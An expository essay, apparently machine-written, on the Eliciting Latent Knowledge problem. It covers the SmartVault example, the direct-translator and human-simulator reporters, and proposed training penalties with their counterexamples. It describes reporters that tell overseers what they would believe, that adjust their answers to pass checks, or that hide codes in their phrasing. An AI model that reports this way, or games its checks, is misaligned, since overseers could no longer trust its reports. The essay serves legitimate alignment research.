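# Honest Reporting and Transparency in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge Problem

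## The eliciting latent knowledge problem and its terms

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot observe or check. "Latent" knowledge is information in the system's internal workings that affects what it does but does not show in its ordinary output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem under this name in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They thought it central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because a capable system may work out basic facts about the consequences of its actions that its overseers never learn.

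### The SmartVault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of the SmartVault, a security system that protects a diamond from thieves. It is a building full of sensors and actuators (the machinery that acts on the room). The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to coordinate the machinery against a skilled robber, so an AI system operates it.

The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might carry out, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch these forecasts and judge whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure looks for an action sequence whose forecast the judges would approve. Many of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, but the procedure can still use them because the judges evaluate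 only a video of the result.

However, a plan can produce footage of the diamond on its pedestal without keeping the diamond safe, because a fake may have replaced it or something may have interfered with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. The judge sees a diamond and approves, and training moves the system towards plans that let such thieves succeed. The system might predict the trick in every detail and still select the plan, because training rewarded pictures of a safe diamond.

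Christiano and colleagues don't object to adding more cameras, which would help for a while, but they doubt that cameras would hold up against a planner sophisticated enough to tamper with all of them. They also dislike the prospect of an owner having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own security system. A human guard in the room is just one more sensor, because in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report. People could also refuse to build systems whose plans nobody understands, but if such systems work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build them anyway. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for the missing fact inside the predictor.

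### The predictor and the reporter

The argument that the predictor contains this fact starts from the accuracy of its forecasts. Once someone has tampered with the camera, its images no longer depend on the room in the usual way, so a predictor that did not account for the tampering would have no good basis for forecasting them. For instance, if it accounted for the theft but not the photograph on the lens, it would wrongly forecast an empty pedestal.

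A single correct forecast proves little, because a predictor that represented neither the theft nor the photograph would also forecast a diamond on a pedestal and be right by luck. The argument requires a predictor that gets the footage right over many plans, including those where the tampering fails or leaves a trace. Some of the informal signs of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues list fit this reading, such as a feature of the model's computation that reliably correlates with the fact in question and on which the model's accuracy depends. They admit that they have no formal account of knowledge, put "knows" in quotation marks, and rely on cases that nobody would seriously dispute. One such case is a system that plans around a convincing fake and forecasts the footage correctly because of the fake.

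The reporter is the component that is supposed to bring the fact out. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as working in two stages: it infers what is happening, then turns the result into a video. The reporter is a second "head", an extra output module that shares the predictor's first stage but answers questions instead of producing video. They acknowledge that a real network may not divide so neatly. A judge who has watched a reassuring forecast can ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is "no", the judge can reject the plan without learning how the theft worked or anything else about the state of the machine.

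ARC sets strict requirements for a solution. With the reporter attached, the system must do its original job about as well and as fast as before, and training it must not take much more computation. Above all, it must never give an answer when it unambiguously "knows" that another answer is better. This requirement covers only plain questions with plain answers, which Christiano and colleagues call narrow elicitation. They also remark that questions about the diamond concern objective properties of the outside world, not what the AI system is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying", so the problem does not yet involve sincerity.

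Most of the later discussion refers to two imaginary reporters. The direct translator translates the predictor's conclusions about the room into human concepts. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the forecast video and the list of actions. In ARC's words, the first gives what the human "should believe" and the second what the human "would believe". The two reporters agree when a clumsy robber carries off the diamond in full view. But when the photograph is on the lens, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the simulator's is that it is safe.

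In ARC's sense, a person "should" believe what follows from the predictor's information, even if they don't have that information. A careful person who watches the faked footage may therefore reasonably believe that the diamond is safe, since nothing on the screen suggests otherwise, and still not believe what they "should". The human simulator doesn't need any wish to deceive. It correctly answers what a viewer would say, which is not the question anyone meant to ask.

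Later work still uses this pair of reporters without the original story. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under oversight of varying quality, explains the problem through the same two. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) widens the second into an "evaluation simulator", because the mechanism that marks the answers need not reduce to a human's assessment. It might be a panel of people with AI assistants, or an automatic test.

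Christiano and colleagues often call the answers they want "honest", and a reporter that gives them an "honest reporter". But they also say that work on ELK can set aside the problem of defining "honesty" for now. That is a sensible way to start research, but it leaves the word without a fixed meaning, and several related words are used for the same idea.

### Truthfulness, honesty, lying and legibility

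An everyday example helps distinguish these terms. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) mentions a company spokesperson who repeats a falsehood in good faith while colleagues elsewhere in the company know it is false. Suppose she announces that the waste water from the company's riverside factory is safe, but the company's laboratory has tested the water and found that it is not.

Her announcement is not truthful. Truthfulness means saying what is true, whatever the speaker believes, and we can check it by testing the water. *Truthful and honest AI*, Evans's call for research proposals, similarly defines a truthful AI system as one that avoids false statements and false answers.

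She is still honest, because by Evans's definition an honest system asserts only what it believes, and so does she. Honesty and truthfulness can each occur without the other. Evans gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. It can honestly say so, or it can say the Earth is round because that answer does better in science quizzes, which would be truthful but dishonest. Evans also cautions that it can be unclear what it means for a language model to believe a statement, which affects every use of these terms.

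Friedl and colleagues avoid part of that difficulty with a thinner notion of honesty. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world that assigns probabilities to possible facts. An answer to a question is honest if and only if no other answer is more probable according to that model, given what the agent observes. If a weather system gives sunshine a probability of 0.6 and rain and fog 0.2 each, the honest answer is that the sun is shining. This definition doesn't require intention or inner conviction. Below, "honesty" has this thin sense unless the discussion requires a fuller one.

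The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to someone else that the speaker believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. By this definition, the spokesperson does not lie. A statement also does not have to be false to be a lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Ibbieta lies when he tries to mislead his interrogators by saying that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, even though the comrade turns out to be there.

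Evans and colleagues propose a different test for AI systems because they doubt that beliefs and intentions can be found in many of them. They define an AI "lie" as a false statement that results from strong selection for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. Ibbieta's remark would not qualify, since it was true. The two definitions therefore differ in more than strictness, and readers need to know which one is in use to interpret a finding that a model "lied".

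A sincere assertion is the positive counterpart of a lie. To assert is to claim "that something is the case", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, and the assertion is sincere when the speaker believes it. J. L. Austin compared the insincerity of a lie to that of a promise made without meaning to keep it, according to an older version of the same entry. Marsili (2017) defines lying as insincere assertion, without requiring an intention to deceive. The spokesperson's announcement is a sincere assertion, but the movement of the laboratory meter's needle is not an assertion.

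On the traditional account, lying requires making a statement, and a statement requires conventional signs. The word "WOMEN" on a restroom door is a conventional sign. Women going in and out of the door are a natural sign, and a passer-by can learn the same thing from either. But a person can make a statement, and therefore lie, only with conventional signs. A meter's needle, unlike a speaker's words, is a natural sign. It can misinform if it sticks or needs recalibrating, but nobody would call it insincere.

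The last term is legibility, which is also what "transparency" means below. A system is legible to the extent that people can find out what it represents internally, whether or not the system reports it. In the factory case, legibility depends on the laboratory's records. If any citizen can inspect them, the company is legible about its waste water even when its spokesperson refuses to comment or lies. If the records are closed to the public, even an honest spokesperson is no help, because the spokesperson does not know what the company knows. Evans and colleagues observe that we might then say the company has lied to us, even though the spokesperson has not. They expect that AI systems with many entangled parts could produce falsehoods in the same way, with no identifiable part that says what it does not believe.

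### Honest speaker or readable instrument

A system can be honest without being legible, because honesty restricts only what it states. Evans and colleagues define honesty as a conditional: for every statement S, if the system states S, then it believes S. As they note, a system that states nothing meets this condition perfectly, but it would be useless in the SmartVault. The diamond's owner needs the converse, so that if the predictor has registered that the diamond is gone, the answer to the question discloses it. Evans treats this willingness to answer as a separate property, candour, which makes an honest system more useful but is not part of honesty. Likewise, withholding information is not lying on the traditional definition. Yet the summary of Evans's research call describes honest systems as ones that "accurately report what they believe", which is closer to what the owner needs than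 the definition a page later in the same document.

Descriptions of ELK divide along the same line. Friedl and colleagues describe it as the problem of designing a training strategy that yields a capable AI system "which honestly reports its beliefs". This treats the system as an agent that has beliefs and answers questions about them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the research group EleutherAI, instead locates the problem in the lack of surefire ways to understand what models believe. If a system knows something that people do not, they cannot be sure of recovering it by examining the system.

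ARC's report leaves room for seeing the wanted reporter either as a speaker that does not lie or as an instrument that makes a model's contents readable. The reporter answers in English sentences and is trained to give good answers, which makes it look like a speaker. But Christiano and colleagues also consider the case where a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, so that one could "read off" the answer by looking at the neuron, with no reporter and no question. They regard such methods as extremely closely related to training a reporter. Nobody would call the neuron honest, and if the translator does the same work for concepts scattered through the network in a more complicated way, it is not obvious that "honest" describes it any better. If the translator is more than a reading device, one has to say what it believes and whether those beliefs are the predictor's or its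 own.

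## How the direct translator and the human simulator produce answers

Whether a reporter has beliefs of its own depends partly on what it computes. A trained network is too complex for anyone to follow its computation step by step, so Christiano and colleagues work out what the reporter computes in a simplified case where the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net.

### Bayes nets and ARC's test case

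A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. A small net for the vault might start with "Does a robber get in?", with arrows to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and "Has someone tampered with the camera?". Both would point to "What does the video show?". The probability of a complete story, such as one where a robber takes the diamond without tampering with the camera and the video shows an empty pedestal, is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

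Running a Bayes net forwards is easy. One picks a value for the robber, then values for the diamond and the camera, then a video. Inference works backwards from an observation to what would explain it. In principle, one can list every possible combination of values, remove those that contradict the observation, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. A large net has too many combinations to list, so it needs an approximate method.

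The predictor in ARC's test case uses a very large Bayes net, whose nodes might range from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. It fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the actions, computes the joint probabilities of all the other nodes, and uses them to predict the second part of the video. If it predicts that the video will show a diamond because a robber will have tampered with the camera, those probabilities must include the tampering somewhere. The person, who has a different net, sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers the values of her other nodes, and answers a question using the one or two nodes it concerns.

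Christiano and colleagues admit that a real model would be messier, with rules of thumb, deduction and different methods for different situations. But they want a way of training reporters that works however the predictor reasons, so it must also work for a predictor like this one. They suspect that the messiness would, if anything, make the training harder. This is a fair reason to look for failures in the test case, but it is weaker evidence that any actual reporter will closely resemble the two described below.

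### The direct translator and the map c

The direct translator relies on the idea that each node in the person's net is a function of some nodes in the predictor's. In ARC's example, the person has one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for every point in space, and the value of each is whatever lies at that point. To translate, the reporter goes through the points until it finds the diamond, checks which of the person's values covers those coordinates, and sets her node to that value. It then answers the question from her nodes, as she would.

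Christiano and colleagues compare the translator to a dictionary. Its entry for "the diamond is in the room" might be that the predictor's 38th node has the same value as its 187th. Such an entry is useful only if those two nodes have the meanings it relies on, and a change in the predictor's net could turn the translator's answers into gibberish.

Christiano wrote this procedure as a formula in 2021, before the ARC report came out. In his notation, a model of the world has four parts. For the person, S is the set of possible histories of the world, such as "the diamond stays on its pedestal all night". P gives each history a probability before any evidence. Ω is the set of possible observations, here videos, and O gives the video that each history would produce. The predictor has its own S′, P′ and O′ but shares Ω with the person because both models describe the same footage. A single history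 is s for the person and s′ for the predictor, and ω is the particular video being considered. In the vault, ω also includes the list of actions, since the person sees that too.

The expression P(s | O(s) = ω) stands for the probabilities that the person gives to the various histories once she has ruled out all those that would have produced a different video. The last ingredient is a function called Answer, which takes a question q and a set of probabilities over human histories and returns a reply in ordinary language. The direct translator's reply is then

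IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The formula works from the inside out. First, inference in the predictor's own model gives the predictor's histories that fit the video, each with its probability. The correspondence map c then turns each of those histories into a human history and carries its probability over. If several of the predictor's histories turn into the same human history, such as one with the diamond an inch to the left and one with it an inch to the right, their probabilities are added. Finally, Answer looks up the reply.

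The map c does all the translating, but nothing so far shows that it exists. Christiano and colleagues say they have no precise account of what these functions should do, or even why they should exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because each corresponds somehow to the real world, so one could map the predictor's net to the real world and then to the person's net.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a more definite result for a restricted case. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about a pair of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable must account for everything the two observations have in common, so that once its value is known, one observation gives no further information about the other. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, exactly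 when her variable can also be worked out from either observation alone.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It can be determined from any one portion of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no further information about a distant portion. Bob's variable must contain all the information the two portions share, which includes the temperature, so his variable must determine it. The condition is also necessary, because Bob might use the first observation itself as his hidden variable, and Alice's concept would then have to be computable from that observation. The same reasoning applies to the second observation.

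If Alice is the person and Bob is the predictor, the theorem guarantees that a map like c exists for some human concepts. Its application to the SmartVault is limited. The theorem assumes that the two agents agree about the relevant observations, but the person and the predictor may expect quite different footage from the same plan. Another version covers concepts that meet the conditions only approximately, but it limits Alice's uncertainty on average, and a rare event such as an expert forgery hardly affects an average.

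Other work assumes a map with a convenient form. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes situations by the strengths of their features and uses a linear function, in effect a fixed table of weights, to turn the model's features into human ones. An overseer with that function could base her beliefs on the model's own features, which the paper likens to querying an ELK reporter. Christiano and colleagues worry about cases where c is far more complicated. The rest of this section assumes that a suitable c exists, and leaves aside what it discards and whether it is the only one.

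### The human simulator's detour through the video

The human simulator takes much less from the predictor. It copies over only the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast for the second part, and then does what the person would do with them:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

This is the previous formula without the primes and the c. The function Answer and the video ω are the same. The simulator needs a model of how the person reasons. It can contain its own model or use the predictor's, since a good predictor may already have one for forecasting what people do. The formula also describes an idealised person who weighs the evidence without mistakes, so any remaining error is not due to carelessness.

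ω appears in both formulas, so the translator's advantage does not depend on a hidden sensor. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams data to a human operator from its camera and its LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. The operator receives every LiDAR reading the drone does but can't interpret them, so the drone may have a much better idea of the shapes around it. In the vault, the person likewise has the full list of actions but cannot tell what they will do.

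The two formulas look like rival ways of answering from a video, but the simulator can also be seen as a rival to c. It too starts from the predictor's state and ends with human histories, only by a longer route. For a single history s′ in the predictor's model, the route is

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

On the right, O′(s′) is the video that the predictor expects from s′, and the rest is the person's inference from that video. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* calls this an "observation filtered mapping". Information in s′ that does not show up in the video does not affect the answer.

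In one of the predictor's histories, the diamond is on its pedestal and the camera works. In another, the diamond is gone and the camera shows a perfect forgery. The map c sends the first to "safe" and the second to "stolen, with a faked camera". But both histories produce the same video, so c* has to send both to the same human verdict, almost certainly "safe".

The indirect map can also change its answer when hardly anything in the room has changed. If one corner of the forgery peels away, the person can see that something is wrong, and c* switches to "faked". Christiano and colleagues suggest that this could help people catch a simulator. If two situations are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, people have reason to suspect the reporter is a simulator.

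Both reporters can be written as short programs for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. ARC's predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell shape that moves diagonally. Suppose someone asks how likely such an object is to be at a certain place and time. The translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds up the probabilities of the predictor's possible histories that contain the pattern at that place and time. The simulator reduces each possible history to its cell counts, works out how probable a person would find the object given those counts, multiplies that by the history's probability, and adds up the results.

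In an example from *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, people distinguish "still life", which stays as it is, from "soup", which churns unpredictably. They build thick walls of still life to protect something they care about. An adversary then turns part of a wall into soup that keeps its cell counts looking like those of still life. The direct translator answers "soup" because the cells are soup. The human simulator works from the counts, so it answers that the wall is intact.

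### A worked example with numbers

As an illustration, suppose the person's model of the vault has only three histories. Before seeing any video, she assigns a probability of 0.98 to the diamond being safe, 0.019 to a theft that the camera would show, and 0.001 to a theft with a faked camera. She can't make sense of the list of actions, so it doesn't change these probabilities. The video then shows a diamond on the pedestal.

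The first and third histories would certainly produce that video, and the second would not. Removing the second leaves a total probability of 0.98 + 0.001 = 0.981. The probability that the diamond is safe is now 0.98 / 0.981, or about 0.999, so the simulator's answer is "safe".

The predictor has the same video and list of actions, but its model includes what the actions do to the camera. After inference, it assigns probability 0.95 to histories in which the diamond has left the building and a forged image covers the lens, and 0.05 to histories in which the plan failed and the diamond is still there. The predictor's model describes these histories in terms of positions and voltages. The map c converts that description into the person's terms, and the direct translator answers "gone".

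| History in the person's terms | Person's probability before the video | Would it show a diamond? | Simulator's probability after the video | Translator's probability after the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 0.98 | Yes | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| Visible theft | 0.019 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Theft with faked camera | 0.001 | Yes | 0.001 | 0.95 |

Making the person more suspicious would not help much. Suppose she thought a faked camera was a hundred times more likely, with a probability of 0.1, and lowered "safe" to 0.881. The same calculation would still give about 0.90 for "safe". The video fits both remaining histories equally well, so watching it does not change their relative odds. The simulator would answer "gone" only if she thought a forgery was more likely than a safe diamond before watching the video.

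Now suppose a different plan leads to a video of an empty pedestal. In the person's model, only the visible theft fits this video, so its probability rises to 1 and the simulator answers "gone". The predictor's state is a theft with a working camera, which c maps to "visible theft", so the translator also answers "gone". The reporters agree because the video shows what happened, so training on cases like this may produce either of them.

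The simulator has no bias towards good news. If a camera fault showed an empty pedestal while the diamond was still on it, the same procedure would lead the simulator to report a theft.

So far the video has been fixed, but a judge deciding whether to allow a plan has only a forecast, which may spread its probability over several videos. In an example that uses ARC's numbers, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. The plan has a feature that looks harmless, such as repeated access to one location in the computer's memory, but can corrupt the camera. The predictor takes this into account and assigns a probability of 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. The person notices the feature but misses its significance, and assigns 1% each to tampering and a successful defence. If she saw a diamond on the video, she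 would consider the two explanations equally likely.

The simulator multiplies the predictor's 50% chance of a reassuring video by the person's even split between the two explanations. This gives a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe, where the direct translator would report 49% and 1%. The simulator's figures match neither the predictor's nor the person's own forecast, which was 1% for each. They are what she would conclude, on average, after watching videos that turned up as often as the predictor expects.

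### Inference and mapping

The direct translator runs inference in the predictor's model, applies c and looks up the answer. The human simulator runs inference in the person's model from the forecast video and looks up the answer with the same function. Neither program includes a step for choosing whether to be candid, compares its answer with alternatives that might be more advantageous, or has a variable for whether the person ends up deceived.

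The human simulator uses only the video from the predictor's state. When the video is faked, that state also represents the theft, in the predictor's own terms, but the simulator never concludes that the diamond is gone, so it has no such conclusion to withhold.

Christiano and colleagues also consider more complex reporters. If trainers compare a reporter's answers across many situations and penalise suspicious patterns, a bad reporter might start with the simulator's answers and adjust them until they pass the checks. It would be much more natural to call this reporter dishonest, because it would select answers for their effect on the checker. The plain human simulator does not select answers in this way. To make it answer "gone" in the faked case, one would have to give it more of the predictor's state than the video and replace the person's inference with c, which would make it the direct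 translator.

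## Why correct training answers do not guarantee an honest reporter

Nobody can write a direct translator by hand for a large network, because that would require understanding the predictor's state well enough to spell out the map c. Trainers have to search for one. They ask a network questions about the vault, compare its answers with answers people have supplied, and compute a loss, a number that grows with the disagreement. Gradient descent, the usual search procedure, then changes the network's parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. The search may well find a reporter with almost no loss, but that reporter could be the human simulator, since it also has almost no loss.

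### Two reporters with the same loss

In the simplest plan that Christiano and colleagues consider, a weak AI system operates the vault during training. It may tamper with the camera, but only clumsily, so people can tell what happened from the video and the actions. The trainers leave out harder cases because they would often label them wrongly. In every remaining case, a person would reach the correct conclusion. Both reporters therefore answer correctly, and more examples of this kind will not distinguish one reporter from the other.

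Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator over the translator. Suppose the diamond is gone, but a labeller mistakes a reflection in the display case for it and records "safe". The translator's answer, "gone", is marked wrong, while a simulator that models how people misread reflections is marked right. Christiano and colleagues call the simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since human judgment did produce them. They estimate that if a reporter could learn translation from 10,000 examples, trainers could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. If it needed a billion flawless examples, the error rate would have to be about one in a billion. The remedies they suggest include penalising only answers that a person confidently judges worse than an alternative, and rechecking the few labels that have an outsized influence on the result. But they mostly set errors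 aside, because the translator and the simulator would still score equally well with perfect labels.

Trainers could also look for cases where they know more than a viewer does. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only a few of the others finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer answers incorrectly. However, a reporter that checks all one hundred, still using only human concepts, answers correctly without translating anything. It fails only when the attack relies on something outside human understanding, such as an unfamiliar physical effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. No person could have planned that attack, so the training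 data contains no correct label for it.

AI assistants could teach people enough to label more cases. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would cover every case, because gradient descent may discover some things about the world with far less computation than it takes to explain them. They still use the name "human simulator" for a reporter that imitates the best human judgment available with this help.

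### Attempts to break the tie

If the answers given in training cannot distinguish the reporters, something else has to. Christiano and colleagues write that using "information beyond the behavior seems necessary", since many reporters will achieve a good loss and some of them will behave badly on new cases. They therefore look at a reporter's parameters and the computation it performs. Training then minimises a sum:

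total = loss on the questions + λ × penalty

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. With perfect labels, the two losses are equal, so training favours whichever reporter has the smaller penalty. The aim is to find a penalty that is always smaller for the translator.

ARC tests such ideas by looking for a single plausible situation in which they fail. Such a counterexample shows that a method is not guaranteed to work, though it may still work in most cases.

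A penalty on complexity looks promising because the simulator needs the person's whole model of the world, including the relationships between her concepts, and a way of doing inference in it. The translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. Trainers could widen this gap by training a separate reporter for one kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator would then need just a few definitions, while the simulator would still need the rest of the person's model to answer well.

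But the simulator's complexity depends on the person's model, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator's can keep increasing. For example, the reporter might have to say how many people are in a room that the predictor models using low-level physics. The definition of a person gets longer if the predictor describes the room as molecules rather than solid bodies, and longer still with atoms, then fields. Past some point, the complexity penalty selects the simulator, even if the reporter only has to answer that one question.

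The Game of Life shows this more exactly. The translator has to store the cell pattern of every object, which takes space in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how the object behaves, and a rule such as "it moves diagonally" is as short for an object of five million cells as for one of five. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is unrealistic and could not go on forever, since the physical world has finite complexity, but they add that the internals of existing networks already look complicated enough to make translation a complex task.

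The simulator may also not need its own way of interpreting questions, because its model of people already includes one. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a write-up of joint work with Christiano, compares two systems that draw the same logical conclusions about the world but turn them into answers differently. The honest system translates the question into its internal language, looks up the answer and translates it back. The simulator treats the question as a string of characters and searches its conclusions for what a person would reply. The honest system might recover the meanings of words from the same model of people, without having to learn them separately, but this would be hard if the model represents people neuron by neuron. If the model instead represents people's reasoning together with their biases, copying word meanings from it would also copy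 their mistakes.

ARC's next idea is to penalise reporters that rely on late, or "downstream", steps in the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the predicted video last, so it is suspicious if a reporter needs it. A reporter can read any of the predictor's intermediate results, but the penalty counts all the computation that went into the ones it reads. The penalty also counts the reporter's own computation, because otherwise a reporter could avoid it by reading only the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

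Suppose the predictor simulates a night minute by minute, and each minute takes one unit of computation. A robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond at minute 10, and the screen rips in view of the camera at minute 50. The translator can answer "gone" after 10 units. The simulator needs 50, because what a person will conclude depends on whether the screen rips.

The counterexample reverses the order of events. At minute 5, a very competent robber makes the camera show a safe diamond for the rest of the night. He will steal the diamond at minute 30, but only if he can do so undetected. A person's belief that the diamond is safe is therefore settled by minute 5, although the diamond's actual fate is not settled until minute 30. A reporter could save computation by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be there or that a person will think so. In training,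 where people judge correctly, this shortcut never produces a wrong answer, and if it ever saves time there, the penalty favours it. The resulting reporter mixes translation with simulation, and it fails in the case the vault's owner cares about, answering "safe" when the diamond is stolen and the camera hides the theft.

A different approach, raised in an early 2022 competition for ELK proposals, is to reward varied answers. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the simulator, unlike the translator, must give the same answers about any two worlds that produce the same video. Trainers might therefore reward a reporter whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's state changes.

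A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a number from which a program generates random-looking choices. It works out which histories a person would consider possible after watching the video, and how probable she would find each one. It then uses the seed to pick one and answers as if that history were true. In the worked example with three histories, it would report a faked camera for about one reassuring video in a thousand, regardless of whether anyone had faked the camera. Its answers would vary much more on questions the video leaves open, such as what a closed bag contains.

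Several entrants tried to repair the idea by rewarding answers that help another AI system, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. A reporter could then hide a code in its phrasing or, if trainers restrict the phrasing, in claims that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that blocked the easy codes because it thought the harder ones required a further pessimistic assumption about the world.

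One prizewinning entry penalised reporters whose answers change suddenly between similar situations. Suppose a robber repeatedly raises a screen showing a film of the diamond, faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator says much the same about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". However, trainers have to judge how similar two situations are from the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the facts, so the translator's answers also change suddenly.

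Most of these counterexamples assume that imitating people is much easier than translating. Nobody has shown that this holds for real networks, and Christiano and colleagues became less sure that the difficulty is fundamental. They had thought the hard part was finding any training objective that favours the translator, but several of their techniques seemed able to do so in the simplest cases. If they had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. They would trust the alarming answer because a reporter that does well in training and fails later most likely fails by giving the answer a person would have given.

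### Honest answers in a causal influence diagram

ARC argues from examples, while Friedl and colleagues prove general results in a setting they define precisely with causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a Bayes net that also has decision nodes, which represent an agent's choices, and utility nodes, which measure how well the agent does. An arrow from a node into a decision means that the agent knows that node's value when it decides.

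The main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives a question and measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and its decision is the answer it gives. Sunshine influences the measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to them. It has no arrow from sunshine to the utility, because sunshine is "latent" for the developers, meaning that they do not observe it and cannot make the reward depend on it directly. A single agent takes the place of ARC's predictor and reporter.

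A policy assigns an answer, or a probability for each possible answer, to every combination of question and measurements. A diagram represents a change in circumstances by changing some of its probability tables. For example, the reports might come from a hotter country, or the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". Friedl and colleagues call each set of circumstances a distribution. An agent is robustly capable if it adopts the best policy for every distribution. If its reward depended on the actual wind, a robustly capable agent that learned of the jam would stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

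To define honesty, they use two diagrams. The objective model, M*, describes how the environment really works, and the subjective model, Mᴬ, describes how the agent takes it to work. Definition 6 then puts the thin sense of honesty into symbols. The answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if and only if, for every possible value ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

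where both probabilities come from Mᴬ. An agent counts as honest only if all its answers meet this condition, under every distribution. Whether this is honesty in the ordinary sense is a separate question, but the definition makes it possible to prove when an honest answer is also true.

### When honest answers are also true

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on his linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly tell him that a player is offside and he repeats their call, his statement is false, but he is still honest because it is his best guess.

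Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes that someone has bribed them, so when they correctly report that a goal was onside, he rules it offside. He too is honest and wrong, but he had the information he needed and made the mistake because his model of the world was wrong.

Developers cannot reward honesty directly if they cannot see what an agent believes, but they might still reward true answers. The referee example shows why this could work. Suppose an infallible video review checks every decision, and the referee earns one point for each correct call. His expected reward for calling "offside" or "onside" is the probability he gives to that call being correct. He does best by making the call he thinks is more likely to be correct, which is the honest one, even though it will sometimes turn out to be false.

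Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honest and truthful answers are the same. The agent must be "in a position to correctly guess" Y, meaning that whatever it observes, one value of Y is the most probable in the objective model and is almost certainly the true one. There is then a capability threshold above which the agent's best guesses are always correct, so its honest policies for questions about Y are exactly its truthful ones.

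The proof measures capability by regret, the expected utility an agent loses by not using the best policy. It builds on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that as an agent's regret shrinks across all distributions, its subjective model must approach the objective one. Since the observations determine the value of Y, the agent's probability for the true value approaches 1. Once that probability exceeds one half, the true value is the agent's best guess.

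Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent is in a position to guess correctly exactly when its observations make the true value certain, so a referee with 99% accurate linesmen does not qualify, however capable the referee is. Among diagrams with one decision and one utility, the theorem also covers only "almost all" of those in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the decision affects nothing else that influences the utility. A reward that depended on what happened to the diamond after a judge acted on the agent's answer would violate that last condition.

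### Learnable mistakes and perfect feedback

No review is infallible in practice, so Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator makes its own best guess about Y, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. In their example, the agent labels computer code as correct or incorrect, and the evaluator is a human engineer. An evaluation simulator is an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would give.

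Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluators that make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose the engineer misjudges 5% of ordinary programs in ways nobody could predict. For any particular program, the engineer's most probable verdict is still correct, so an honest answer has the best chance of a reward.

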